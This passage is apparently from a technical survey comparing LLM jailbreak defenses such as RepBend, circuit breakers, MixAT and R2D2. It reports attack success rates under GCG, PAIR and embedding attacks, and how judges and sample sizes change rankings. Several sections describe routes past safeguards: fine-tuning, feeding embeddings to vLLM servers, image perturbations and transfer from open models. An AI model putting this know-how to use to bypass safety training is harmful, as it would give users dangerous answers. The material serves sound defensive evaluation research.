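Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, introduced RepBend, a relative of circuit breakers. Let $v_s$ be the change that training makes to a hidden state on safe text, and $v_u$ the change on harmful text. RepBend minimizes

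$$\tfrac12\|v_s\|_2 - \alpha\|v_u\|_2 - \beta\,C + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The first term keeps safe hidden states where they were. The second pushes harmful ones away and, unlike the circuit breaker loss, keeps pushing them away throughout training. Training also raises $C$, the average similarity among the hidden states for harmful requests, so that the model responds to all of these requests in much the same way. The KL term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on safe text.

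Yousefpour and colleagues compared RepBend with six other defended versions of Mistral 7B. Task arithmetic subtracts the weight change that harmful training would add. NPO trains the model away from harmful answers, and RMU pushes the hidden states of harmful text toward a random direction. The "prompts" column averages results over five sets of requests and jailbreak prompts that need no access to the model's internals.

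| Defense | Prompts | GCG | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepBend | 3.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Circuit breakers, released model | 11.4% | 9.4% | 21.7% |
| NPO | 1.2% | 10.0% | 22.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 10.2% | 61.6% | 30.4% |
| R2D2, released model | 17.0% | 8.4% | 44.2% |
| RMU | 11.9% | 11.6% | 50.8% |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 13.9% | 25.0% | 55.8% |

R2D2 ranks second under GCG, fifth under the embedding attack and last on the prompts. Task arithmetic ranks last under GCG but third on the prompts. The seven defenses form 21 pairs, and 5 of them change order between GCG and the embedding attack. Between GCG and the prompts, 10 pairs change order, about as many as two random rankings would produce. On Llama 3, with six defenses and 15 pairs, 2 pairs change order between GCG and the embedding attack and 7 between GCG and the prompts.

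In this experiment, the ranking of defenses under GCG was closer to the ranking under the embedding attack than to the rankings under other text attacks. A plausible reason is that GCG and the embedding attack both optimize an input against the defended model, while ready-made prompts test whether the model recognizes a harmful request in unfamiliar wording. The count is rough because some pairs of defenses are nearly tied. For example, the released circuit breaker model and NPO differ by 0.4 points under the embedding attack.

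Two versions of the same defense can also rank differently. Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit breaker model because they found that it did better than the released one in some settings. Under the embedding attack on Mistral, the released model came second and the retrained one came last.

### The judge and the attack's settings

A second laboratory did not reproduce RepBend's low ASR under embedding attacks. Yousefpour and colleagues report an ASR of 3.3% for the embedding attack on their Llama 3 model. Simko and colleagues attacked the released RepBend model with six versions of an embedding attack and got harmful answers to 73.2% of 41 requests, according to the same HarmBench judge. Part of the difference arises because they kept the most harmful of the six answers to each request. Single versions succeeded on 2% to 37% of requests, so the 3.3% is close to the weakest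 version's result.

Simko and colleagues also introduced a defense of their own, the triplet defense. Its loss for a harmful text is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(h', p) - d(h', h) + m\big),$$

where $h$ is the original hidden state, $h'$ the new one, $p$ the average of the new hidden states for harmful texts, $d$ a distance and $m$ a margin. The loss reaches zero when $h'$ is closer to the shared point $p$ than to its old position by at least $m$. A matching loss keeps harmless states near their old positions and away from $p$. A second version adds hidden-state attacks during training. The table gives the ASR on Llama 3 8B by two judges, for the embedding attacks and for REINFORCE-GCG, the stronger variant of the text attack.

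| Defense | Embedding, HarmBench judge | Embedding, StrongREJECT | Text, HarmBench judge | Text, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 90.2% | 29.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| RepBend | 73.2% | 39.0% | 11.3% | 6.3% |
| Triplet | 65.9% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Triplet with hidden-state attacks | 75.6% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

RepBend beats circuit breakers under both the text and embedding attacks according to the HarmBench judge, and loses under both according to StrongREJECT. The order also changed with the settings of the embedding attack. According to StrongREJECT, one version succeeded on 20% of requests to RepBend and 2% to circuit breakers, while another succeeded on 2% and 12%, respectively. Simko and colleagues warn that a single configuration could favor one defense. Most of the gaps between these two defenses are small, such as 12 against 16 of 41 requests, so the experiment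 probably does not show which is better.

The triplet defense's lead over both is larger and mostly holds across judges. But every paper in this comparison ranks its own new defense first overall, and uneven tuning may explain part of that, as it can with new attacks.

### MixAT and DualAT

CAT trains on small shifts around the plain request, and paraphrasing attacks land far outside that region. *MIXAT* (2025) proposes to move the region. Let $R(x)$ be a set of paraphrases of the request $x$, and $B(x,\epsilon)$ the ball of embedding shifts around it. Four defenses then differ in the set they train on:

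$$\begin{aligned}
\text{CAT:}\quad & B(x,\epsilon)\\
\text{paraphrase-only:}\quad & R(x)\\
\text{DualAT:}\quad & R(x)\cup B(x,\epsilon)\\
\text{MixAT:}\quad & \{x'+\delta \mid x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}
\end{aligned}$$

In the two-dimensional vocabulary used earlier, suppose that "pear", at (4, 3), is a paraphrase of "apple", at (3, 4), and that the radius is 0.5. CAT trains on points within 0.5 of "apple". Paraphrase-only training uses the single point (4, 3). DualAT combines the points near "apple" with the paraphrase, without shifting the paraphrase. MixAT also trains on points near "pear", such as (4.2, 3.3), which the other three methods don't train on.

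MixAT centers the ball on a paraphrase in about half of the training batches and on the plain request in the rest, so it also covers the region CAT trains on. A language model writes the paraphrases with PAP, choosing at random among 40 persuasion techniques. Training Zephyr 7B this way cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. MixAT cost less than CAT partly because it used 300 updates instead of 760.

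When MixAT's developers trained Zephyr only on paraphrases, GCG succeeded on 55% of requests. When they added an embedding attack around each paraphrase, GCG succeeded on 2.5%, and the model still answered about 94% of harmless requests. This is good evidence that training with embedding attacks protects against text suffixes such as GCG's.

The developers also compared MixAT with DualAT at nine shares of paraphrases in training, from 10% to 90%, and MixAT had the lower at-least-one ASR at eight of them.

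### Opposite weaknesses on Zephyr

The main comparison in *MIXAT* covers seven tests on 40 HarmBench requests: direct requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and human-written jailbreaks. The table shows the results of three of these tests for Zephyr 7B and the at-least-one ASR over all seven. The last column is the share of 250 harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Defense | GCG | PAP | PAIR | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
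|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| LAT, tied to the original model's predictions | 45% | 62.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| LAT, trained on ordinary conversations | 20% | 30% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrase-only | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |

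R2D2 and paraphrase-only training are both text defenses, and either can rank far above the other depending on which text attack the tester picks. R2D2 stops every GCG suffix but fails on 65% of requests under PAP. Paraphrase-only training fails on 55% under GCG and 2.5% under PAP. Both have an at-least-one ASR of 77.5%.

The at-least-one ASR can rise but not fall as a tester adds attacks, so two such figures are comparable only if they cover the same attacks. MixAT's rate on Llama 3 was 25% in its own paper and 77% in DAT's tests, which included prompts from a diffusion model.

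*MIXAT* reports its own at-least-one ASR on Zephyr as 12.5% in the text and 15% in the main table, a difference of one request out of 40. The lower figure also appears in a table that leaves out the human-written jailbreaks, which probably explains the mismatch.

None of the seven tests is an embedding attack, so the table does not show how these defenses would rank under one. An embedding attack with no limit on the vectors would probably not produce a ranking either, since Xhonneux and colleagues ran one against their own models as a check and it broke all of them.

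### Two opposite results for PAIR

Xhonneux et al. and *MIXAT* disagree about which of two released models is more robust to PAIR. The table lists their figures alongside others for the same models.

| Test | R2D2 | CAT (Zephyr) |
|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues, 40 HarmBench requests | 40% in the text, 60% in the table | 10% |
| *MIXAT*, main comparison, 40 HarmBench requests | 7.5% | 42.5% |
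| *MIXAT*, two repeat runs | Not run | 17.5% and 5% |
| *MIXAT*, 240 HarmBench requests | Not run | 20.8% |
| *MIXAT*, 40 harmful XSTest requests | 87.5% | 0% |
| Zou and colleagues | 59.9% | Not run |

The two papers almost certainly tested the same models, since GCG's success rate was 0% on R2D2 and 5% on CAT in both.

For CAT, the contradiction mostly disappears once the repeat runs are counted. PAIR's results vary considerably by chance because a language model writes its prompts by random sampling. The three runs in *MIXAT* gave 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%, and the main comparison used the highest. Xhonneux and colleagues' 10% lies within that range. The larger test on 240 requests gave 20.8%, close to the average of the three runs, so about 21% is the best estimate.

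The difference in R2D2's results is harder to explain. Attack success rates of 7.5% and 60% correspond to 3 and 24 of the 40 requests, a far larger gap than the choice of requests would normally produce. Both teams took the first 40 requests from HarmBench's test set, but *MIXAT* skipped the copyright requests because small models have trouble reproducing protected text. Skipping them should have raised *MIXAT*'s success rates, yet it reported the lower rate for R2D2.

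The chat template is a more likely cause, although both teams used it when they ran attacks. R2D2 is unusually sensitive to it. In *MIXAT*, adding the template lowered R2D2's accuracy on MMLU from 56.1% to 47.8%, while CAT's hardly changed. R2D2 also seems to have refused more often in *MIXAT*'s setup, where it answered 30% of 40 harmless requests, compared with 42.5% of the same requests in the test by Xhonneux and colleagues. The difference could come from a different template, the compressed version of the weights that *MIXAT* used, or the method of counting refusals, which Xhonneux and colleagues did by hand.

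The attacker's settings may also matter. *MIXAT* ran 20 three-round conversations per request, with the open model Mixtral writing the prompts and GPT-4o scoring the answers. Xhonneux and colleagues list their training settings in detail but not their settings for PAIR.

*MIXAT* contains evidence that its PAIR search against R2D2 was weak. Prompts that PAIR had built against CAT broke R2D2 on 20% of requests, while PAIR run directly against R2D2 succeeded on 7.5%. The direct search therefore missed working prompts for at least five requests.

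Taken together, the figures favor Xhonneux and colleagues' ranking, in which R2D2 is more vulnerable to PAIR than CAT is, and so does the XSTest result. XSTest's harmful requests are mostly questions, while HarmBench's are mostly commands, and R2D2 tends to refuse commands of any kind.

### Robustness through refusal

A defense can rank higher by refusing more requests. R2D2 has a 0% ASR under GCG, but it answered only a third of the harmless XSTest requests. The LAT model trained on ordinary conversations is a more extreme case. Its at-least-one ASR of 52.5% is lower than those of R2D2, CAT and paraphrase-only training, but it scored 22.9% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. *MIXAT* had to train its own LAT models for Zephyr and found it hard to make them robust without losing usefulness, so this result may not represent the method at its best.

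Some of MixAT's lead also came from refusing more requests, including harmless ones. On Llama 3, it answered 40% of the harmless XSTest requests, against 98% for the undefended model. The released LAT model for Llama 3 answered 63.6%, with an at-least-one ASR of 40% against MixAT's 25%. MixAT therefore stopped 6 more of 40 harmful requests than LAT, but refused 59 more of 250 harmless ones. Usefulness scores are also noisy. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr with different random seeds had the same at-least-one ASR, 12.5%, but answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the harmless requests.

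Yousefpour and colleagues average safety, the share of harmless requests answered and general ability into one score. On Llama 3, the released circuit breaker model had a slightly lower average ASR than the retrained one (8.0% against 8.6%), but it answered 52.4% of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, while the retrained model answered 89.2%. The retrained model's combined score was much higher. Undefended Llama 3 also scored higher than NPO, RMU and task arithmetic, so the ranking depends heavily on weighting the three measures equally.

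Even ability scores can conflict between papers. Yousefpour and colleagues found that RepBend lowered Llama 3's average ability score by about one point, while Simko and colleagues found that it lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 75% to 49%.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by comparing defenses at the same refusal rate. Zou and colleagues did this for their probes, setting the threshold so that the probes and circuit breakers refused about the same share of ordinary conversations. MixAT's developers multiplied the trained add-on weights by factors between 0 and 1.5, which gives each defense a curve of robustness against usefulness. MixAT's curve was better than CAT's on Zephyr.

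### What 40 requests can show

A defense that stops all 40 attacks could still have a true attack success rate of nearly 9%, and one that fails against 17 of them (42.5%) could have a true rate from about 28% to 58%. These are 95% intervals that treat the requests as a random sample.

The gap between two defenses must be wide before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 0 failures against 5, the difference falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and with 0 against 6 it is significant. When failure rates are near 50%, results vary more by chance, so the gap has to be about 22 points, or nine requests. A paired comparison on the same requests could detect smaller differences, but it needs the result for each request, and papers usually publish only totals.

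By this standard, several orderings in the Zephyr table are uncertain. R2D2's 0%, CAT's 5% and MixAT's 12.5% under GCG could come from equally robust models. MixAT's at-least-one ASR of 15% and DualAT's 22.5% are also too close to separate, although MixAT's lead at eight of nine settings makes a real difference likely. The large differences are reliable. R2D2 and paraphrase-only training differ by 22 requests under GCG and 25 under PAP, and MixAT and CAT differ by 22 on at-least-one ASR.

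The repeat runs of PAIR on CAT show that these intervals are too narrow for some attacks. If requests succeeded or failed independently at a fixed rate, three runs would almost never range from 5% to 42.5%. Something that affects a whole run probably changed between them. *MIXAT* found that results varied most between runs for moderately robust models and were steady for very strong and very weak ones.

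The ranking can also change with the dataset the requests come from. R2D2 and CAT both had an at-least-one ASR of 70% on HarmBench under direct requests, PAP, TAP and PAIR. On the harmful XSTest requests, R2D2's rose to 95% and CAT's fell to 35%. Testing more HarmBench requests would not have revealed this difference.

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance. On 240 HarmBench requests and five tests without GCG, the at-least-one attack success rate (ASR) was 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT, compared with 70% and 0% on the first 40 requests. MixAT still had the lower rate, but it was no longer zero. *MIXAT* left GCG out of the larger test because running it would have taken six days on one GPU for each model.

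## When an embedding attack is the right test

How to interpret a successful embedding attack depends on what attackers can send to the model. If they can send vectors, the same attack could happen in practice. If they can send only text, the result can at best help predict whether text attacks would succeed. Testers are tempted to use embedding attacks on every model because they are faster. One can complete MixAT's larger test in under an hour, compared with six days for GCG.

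### Who can feed vectors to a model

People who run a model themselves control all of its inputs, including the embeddings. Schwinn and colleagues designed their embedding attack for this case. They point out that someone could use an open model on consumer hardware to spread dangerous information or try to influence an election, without going through a company's interface.

An attacker with the weights can also change them, which often takes less compute than an embedding attack. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares text attacks with "model tampering", meaning attacks that change a model's inner vectors or its weights. Its embedding attack took 1,200 passes through the model, while its fine-tuning attacks took at most 32. A developer who plans to publish weights should therefore test fine-tuning as well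 as embedding attacks. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release included no tampering attacks. Closed models are also at risk when a company lets customers fine-tune them. Che and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5.

Some servers also let users supply vectors. Companies that host open models usually run them with serving software, which takes requests from many users and passes them to the model. One such program, vLLM, accepts prompt embeddings through its completion and chat interfaces if the operator turns the option on. The user sends a table of numbers with one row per token position. SGLang, a similar program, can take embeddings in place of text or token IDs, and NVIDIA's Dynamo can forward embeddings to vLLM. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* describes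 one ordinary use of the feature, where another system, such as a retrieval pipeline, has already produced the vectors.

An older version of vLLM's documentation tells operators to enable the option to accept embedding vectors only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. Following this advice also keeps strangers from running embedding attacks on the server. On a server open to everyone, the added risk depends on the model. If the model is public and unmodified, an attacker gains little, because they can run the same attack on their own copy. The risk is greater if the model is too large for the attacker's hardware or if the operator has fine-tuned it privately. With a fine-tuned model, the attacker could optimize vectors on the public original and send them to the server, which may work if the fine-tuning changed the model only slightly. Requests made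 of vectors also contain no text, so a filter that reads prompts cannot check them, though a filter that reads the answers still works.

Services that accept only text rule out embedding attacks, which is why the SecPO team, Chen and colleagues, relied on text attacks.

### Images and audio

A model that accepts pictures uses an encoder network to turn them into vectors, which enter the language model alongside the token embeddings. Because pixels can change in small steps, an attacker with the weights can use gradients passed back through the encoder to adjust the picture. But the encoder cannot produce every possible vector, so an image attack has less freedom than an embedding attack that uses the same number of vectors. The same applies to recordings in models that accept audio. An apparently automated answer on vLLM's forum, *How does vllm process multimodal embedding requests*, states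 that vLLM also accepts precomputed image, video and audio embeddings, which would remove the encoder's limits.

An attacker can alter a picture in many ways even when each change is too small to notice. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. If an attacker may move each one by at most 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each value has up to nine options. Specifying one choice for every value takes up to about 477,000 bits, compared with 299 bits for a 20-token suffix to Llama 2.

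In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues used this limit when they attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures, with signed-gradient steps toward a wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 42% to 9% on one set of questions, from 73% to 11% on another and from 56% to 18% on a third. Random changes of the same size did much less damage. On the first set, the model still answered 29% of the questions correctly under all 50 random changes tried. These experiments measured wrong answers, so they show that small pixel changes can steer a model but not how easily they remove a refusal.

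An attacker without the weights can optimize the picture on a related open model and hope that it transfers to the target. The study included three other models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On questions that all three had answered correctly before the attack, pictures optimized against one of them, SkiLa, cut the accuracy of another, Monet, to 0% on one dataset but only to 97% on a second. A tester therefore cannot assume either that such an attack will transfer or that it will fail to.

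Robustness to text attacks may sometimes carry over to images. Chen and colleagues report that a SecPO model also resisted adaptive prompt injections in images, although they had not trained it to do so.

### Models that reason in vectors

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as tokens. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its own hidden states back to itself, often only about ten vectors in place of a long text. For a prompt $x$, it computes

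$$h_i = f_\theta(x, h_1, \dots, h_{i-1})$$

for each step $i$ and then writes the answer from $x$ and all the $h_i$. The user still sends text, so this design does not by itself let anyone supply vectors. The worry is that a text attack could do more damage if small changes in the prompt disturb the vectors.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested this on school math problems. They used GCG to find a few tokens that made a particular wrong answer likely when placed before a problem. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K with five such tokens. CODI is built on the Llama model in the table, and CoLaR on the DeepSeek model.

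| Model | How it reasons | No attack | Five added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | In text | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| CODI | In vectors | 56.0% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | In text | 77.3% | 61.4% |
| CoLaR | In vectors | 27.3% | 0.2% |

Under attack, the accuracy of all five latent reasoning models in the study fell below 5%. To test whether the attack worked through the vectors, the researchers swapped them between runs. Giving CODI the original problem with vectors from the attacked one lowered its accuracy from 56% to 33%. Giving it the attacked problem with the original vectors raised its accuracy from 3% to 26%, so the attack worked partly through the vectors. In another model, RoT, vectors from the attacked problems hardly changed accuracy on the original problems. Swapping vectors also had little effect in the models that reason about pictures, where the answer seems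 to be fixed before the latent reasoning begins.

Part of the gap between the two kinds of model may come from GCG searching less effectively on models that reason in text. These models choose a long chain of tokens between the prompt and the answer, and gradients do not pass easily through those choices. The study measured math accuracy, so how latent reasoning affects refusals is an open question. Text attacks are still the right test for a latent reasoning model behind a text-only service, because users cannot change its hidden vectors directly.

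### The correlation of 0.99

An embedding attack on a text-only model is useful only if its results predict those of text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between the losses from the two kinds of attack on versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. These figures are consistent with a comparison of only four models, so the evidence may be weaker than the correlation suggests.

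The p-value of a correlation $r$ among $n$ models comes from

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

With four models, the two-sided p-value is exactly $1 - r$, so a correlation of 0.9925 gives 0.0075. Because there are so few models, the 95% interval for the true correlation is wide, from about 0.68 to nearly 1.

Within one training recipe, a larger training radius makes a model more resistant to both text and embedding attacks, so the two losses rise together. This suggests that an embedding attack can be used to distinguish lightly trained from heavily trained versions of a model, but it does not show that the attack would work for comparing CAPO with a different defense, such as R2D2.

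An embedding attack can rank models only if it limits the vectors, since an unbounded attack breaks every model.

### *Fast Proxies*: 33 models and three predictors

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with 300 harmful requests on each of 33 open models, including versions hardened with R2D2, CAT, LAT and circuit breakers. For each request, they combined six text attacks, including GCG, PAIR, BEAST and human-written jailbreaks, and tried all 727 resulting prompts on the model, even the intermediate ones that a normal GCG run would discard. They counted a request as broken if two judge models both marked at least one of the answers as harmful.

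They then checked how well three quick tests predicted this result: sending the plain request, a prefilling attack, and an embedding attack. The text attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one GPU, or 144 hours per model. The embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request, or 25 minutes per model, and the other two tests took 1 second.

Plain requests, with no attack, were the best guide to the order of the models. Beyer and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across model families, $\tau$ was 0.83 for plain requests, so about 92% of pairs were in the right order. The embedding attack and prefilling had values of 0.73 and 0.61 (about 87% and 81% of pairs), probably in that order, because Beyer and colleagues describe prefilling as generally the weakest of the three.

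Plain requests usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the text attacks broke almost every time, so they were a poor guide to the text attacks' success rates. The embedding and prefilling attacks followed those rates more closely, regardless of the number of requests.

The embedding attack also ranked models better when there were fewer than 50 requests. Suppose plain requests succeed against a model 2% of the time. With 40 requests, there is a 45% chance that none succeeds, in which case the model looks the same as one that never fails. With 300 requests, that chance is about 0.2%. Many of the defense papers discussed earlier used only 40 requests, too few for a test with plain requests.

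Beyer and colleagues suggest using the quick tests to choose among versions of a model during defense training. They trained Llama 3 with circuit breakers for 1 to 300 steps, and the results of all three tests roughly tracked the success rate of the text attacks. A developer could save a great deal of compute by running the full set of text attacks on only a few versions.

Good agreement across 33 models may not extend to a choice between strong defenses. Those models range from ones that text attacks break almost every time to heavily hardened ones, and any sensible test can separate the extremes. A developer's choice is more like one between the seven defended Mistral models that Yousefpour and colleagues tested. GCG and the embedding attack ranked 5 of the 21 pairs of those models in opposite order, which gives a $\tau$ of only 0.52. Beyer and colleagues also tested only small models,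 and they ask for further checks on larger ones.

### The right order with the wrong rates

A test can rank models perfectly and still badly misstate how often they fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plain request succeeds against each of four models at the rate in the second column. An attacker tries each request 40 times, and each try has the same independent chance of success.

| Model | One plain request | At least one success in 40 tries |
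|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 33% |
| B | 2% | 55% |
| C | 4% | 80% |
| D | 30% | Nearly 100% |

Both columns put the models in the same order, because the chance of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^{40}$, grows with the chance $p$ of a single success. But model C's rate is 3 points higher than model A's in the first test and 47 points higher in the second. A developer who releases any model with a rate below 5% in the first test would release A, B and C, even though a persistent attacker would often break each of them.

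The developer could correct for this by running both tests on several models and fitting a curve between the two sets of rates. The curve would be reliable only for models similar to the ones tested, because real attacks do more than repeat tries. If model A were particularly vulnerable to role-play, PAIR might succeed on 90% of requests. A would then drop from first place to third, while its score on plain requests stayed at 1%.

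### Predicting an attack that nobody has seen

Che and colleagues studied the harder problem of predicting unfamiliar text attacks. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, and saved eight versions of the model during each one. They also included one model released by another team, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%.

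The evaluation used five text attacks and six tampering attacks. The tampering attacks included bounded shifts of the embeddings, shifts of the hidden states at layer 5, pruning (deleting 15% of the weights) and several kinds of fine-tuning. Each attack had to use a single change for all questions, so that it could not force the right answer to each one separately. An attack's score was the rise in accuracy it caused.

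The scores of the embedding and hidden-state attacks were positively correlated with those of the strongest text attack. Predictions of the strongest text attack's score from other text attacks alone had a correlation of 0.77 with its actual score. Adding tampering attacks raised this to 0.83 but did not help to predict the average text attack score, probably because the text attacks' scores were so strongly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97).

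The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a text attack that most of the team could not see, which made it the closest thing to an unfamiliar attack. The correlations were weaker for this attack, and only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still clearly correlated with its success. The embedding attack therefore predicted the well-known text attacks better than the secret one.

The 65 models are also weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because 64 of them come from eight training runs. Versions saved from the same run resemble one another, like the four Gemma models in the CAPO comparison. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the models are not independent and use p-values only as a rough guide.

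They repeated the experiment with nine Llama 3 models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. This is closer to jailbreaking, but nine models were too few for firm conclusions. They found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and the usual text attacks, though tampering attacks did correlate well with Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation.

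The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, and at least as well as the secret attack on 60. A developer can therefore treat the fine-tuning result as a rough upper limit on what text attacks will achieve, though text attacks may achieve much less. For the circuit breaker method, the best text attack raised accuracy from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. The two kinds of attack can also rank defenses differently. RMU held up worse than circuit breakers against the best text attack, with 34% accuracy, but better against the best tampering attack, with 57%.

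### When a predictor breaks

An attack is least reliable as a predictor of other attacks' success when the defense was trained against it. Testing a CAT model with the kind of embedding shifts it trained on mostly measures whether the training worked against those shifts. Suppose that a bounded embedding attack succeeds on 5% of requests to a CAT model and 40% of requests to an R2D2 model, while PAIR succeeds on half of the requests to each. The embedding attack would make CAT look much safer, although a user who rewrites requests in plain language would find both equally easy to break. R2D2's perfect score against GCG was misleading in the same way, because R2D2 was trained against GCG.

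The 33 models in *Fast Proxies* provide a limited check on this problem, because only seven of them were trained against embedding or hidden-state attacks. The good agreement therefore comes mostly from models without such training.

Plain requests have a similar weakness, since ordinary safety training already teaches a model to refuse them. In the Llama 3 tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, refusal training and the full defense would have tied if ranked by plain requests, although PAIR succeeded more often against refusal training.

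Choosing a model by its predictor score also makes the score less reliable, even if the training never used the predictor. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model and keeps the one on which an embedding attack succeeds least often. That version may be the most robust, or the attack may have missed more weaknesses in it than in the others. The more versions the developer compares, the more likely it is that the choice is partly due to such errors. The developer should therefore use the embedding attack to pick a few candidates and then test those with text attacks that were not used in training or selection.

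A weak search, like the one in the first embedding attack on circuit breakers, can also make the prediction inaccurate. The prediction may also fail when the subject matter changes. Che and colleagues found that success at recovering biology knowledge on their own test did not strongly predict results on a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute.

### Matching the test to the attacker

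The table lists the kinds of access an attacker may have, with a suitable test for each. The last row is for testers who need a quick ranking of many text-only models.

| What the attacker can do | Suitable test | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send text only | Suffix attacks, rewriting attacks and human testers, adapted to the defense | These searches found nothing within their budget, but other wording may still work | Ordinary users could get harmful answers, if they can find or copy such a prompt |
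| Send text and write the start of the answer | The same attacks, plus prefilling | The usual openings do not get past the defense, but others might | Users can get past refusals with very little effort |
| Send images or audio | Gradient attacks on the picture or recording, plus text attacks | The model resists changes of the tested size | Attackers with the weights can break the model, and others may succeed through a related open model |
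| Send prompt embeddings to a server | Free embedding vectors, with the server's filters running | Text suffixes of the same length probably fail too, if the search was strong | Users of that interface can break the model, but text-only users may not be able to |
| Fine-tune the model through a company's interface | Fine-tuning on a few harmful or harmless examples | The defense survived the training runs that the tester tried | Customers can remove the defense |
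| Run the model from its weights | Fine-tuning, free embedding vectors and removal of the refusal direction | The result is unusual, and the tester should first suspect a weak search | Anyone with the weights can get harmful answers, but the defense may still stop text attacks |
| Send text only, when the tester needs a quick ranking | At least 50 plain requests, or a bounded embedding attack that the defense did not train on | The model probably ranks near the top, but its failure rate under text attacks is unknown | The model probably ranks near the bottom, and text attacks should confirm it |
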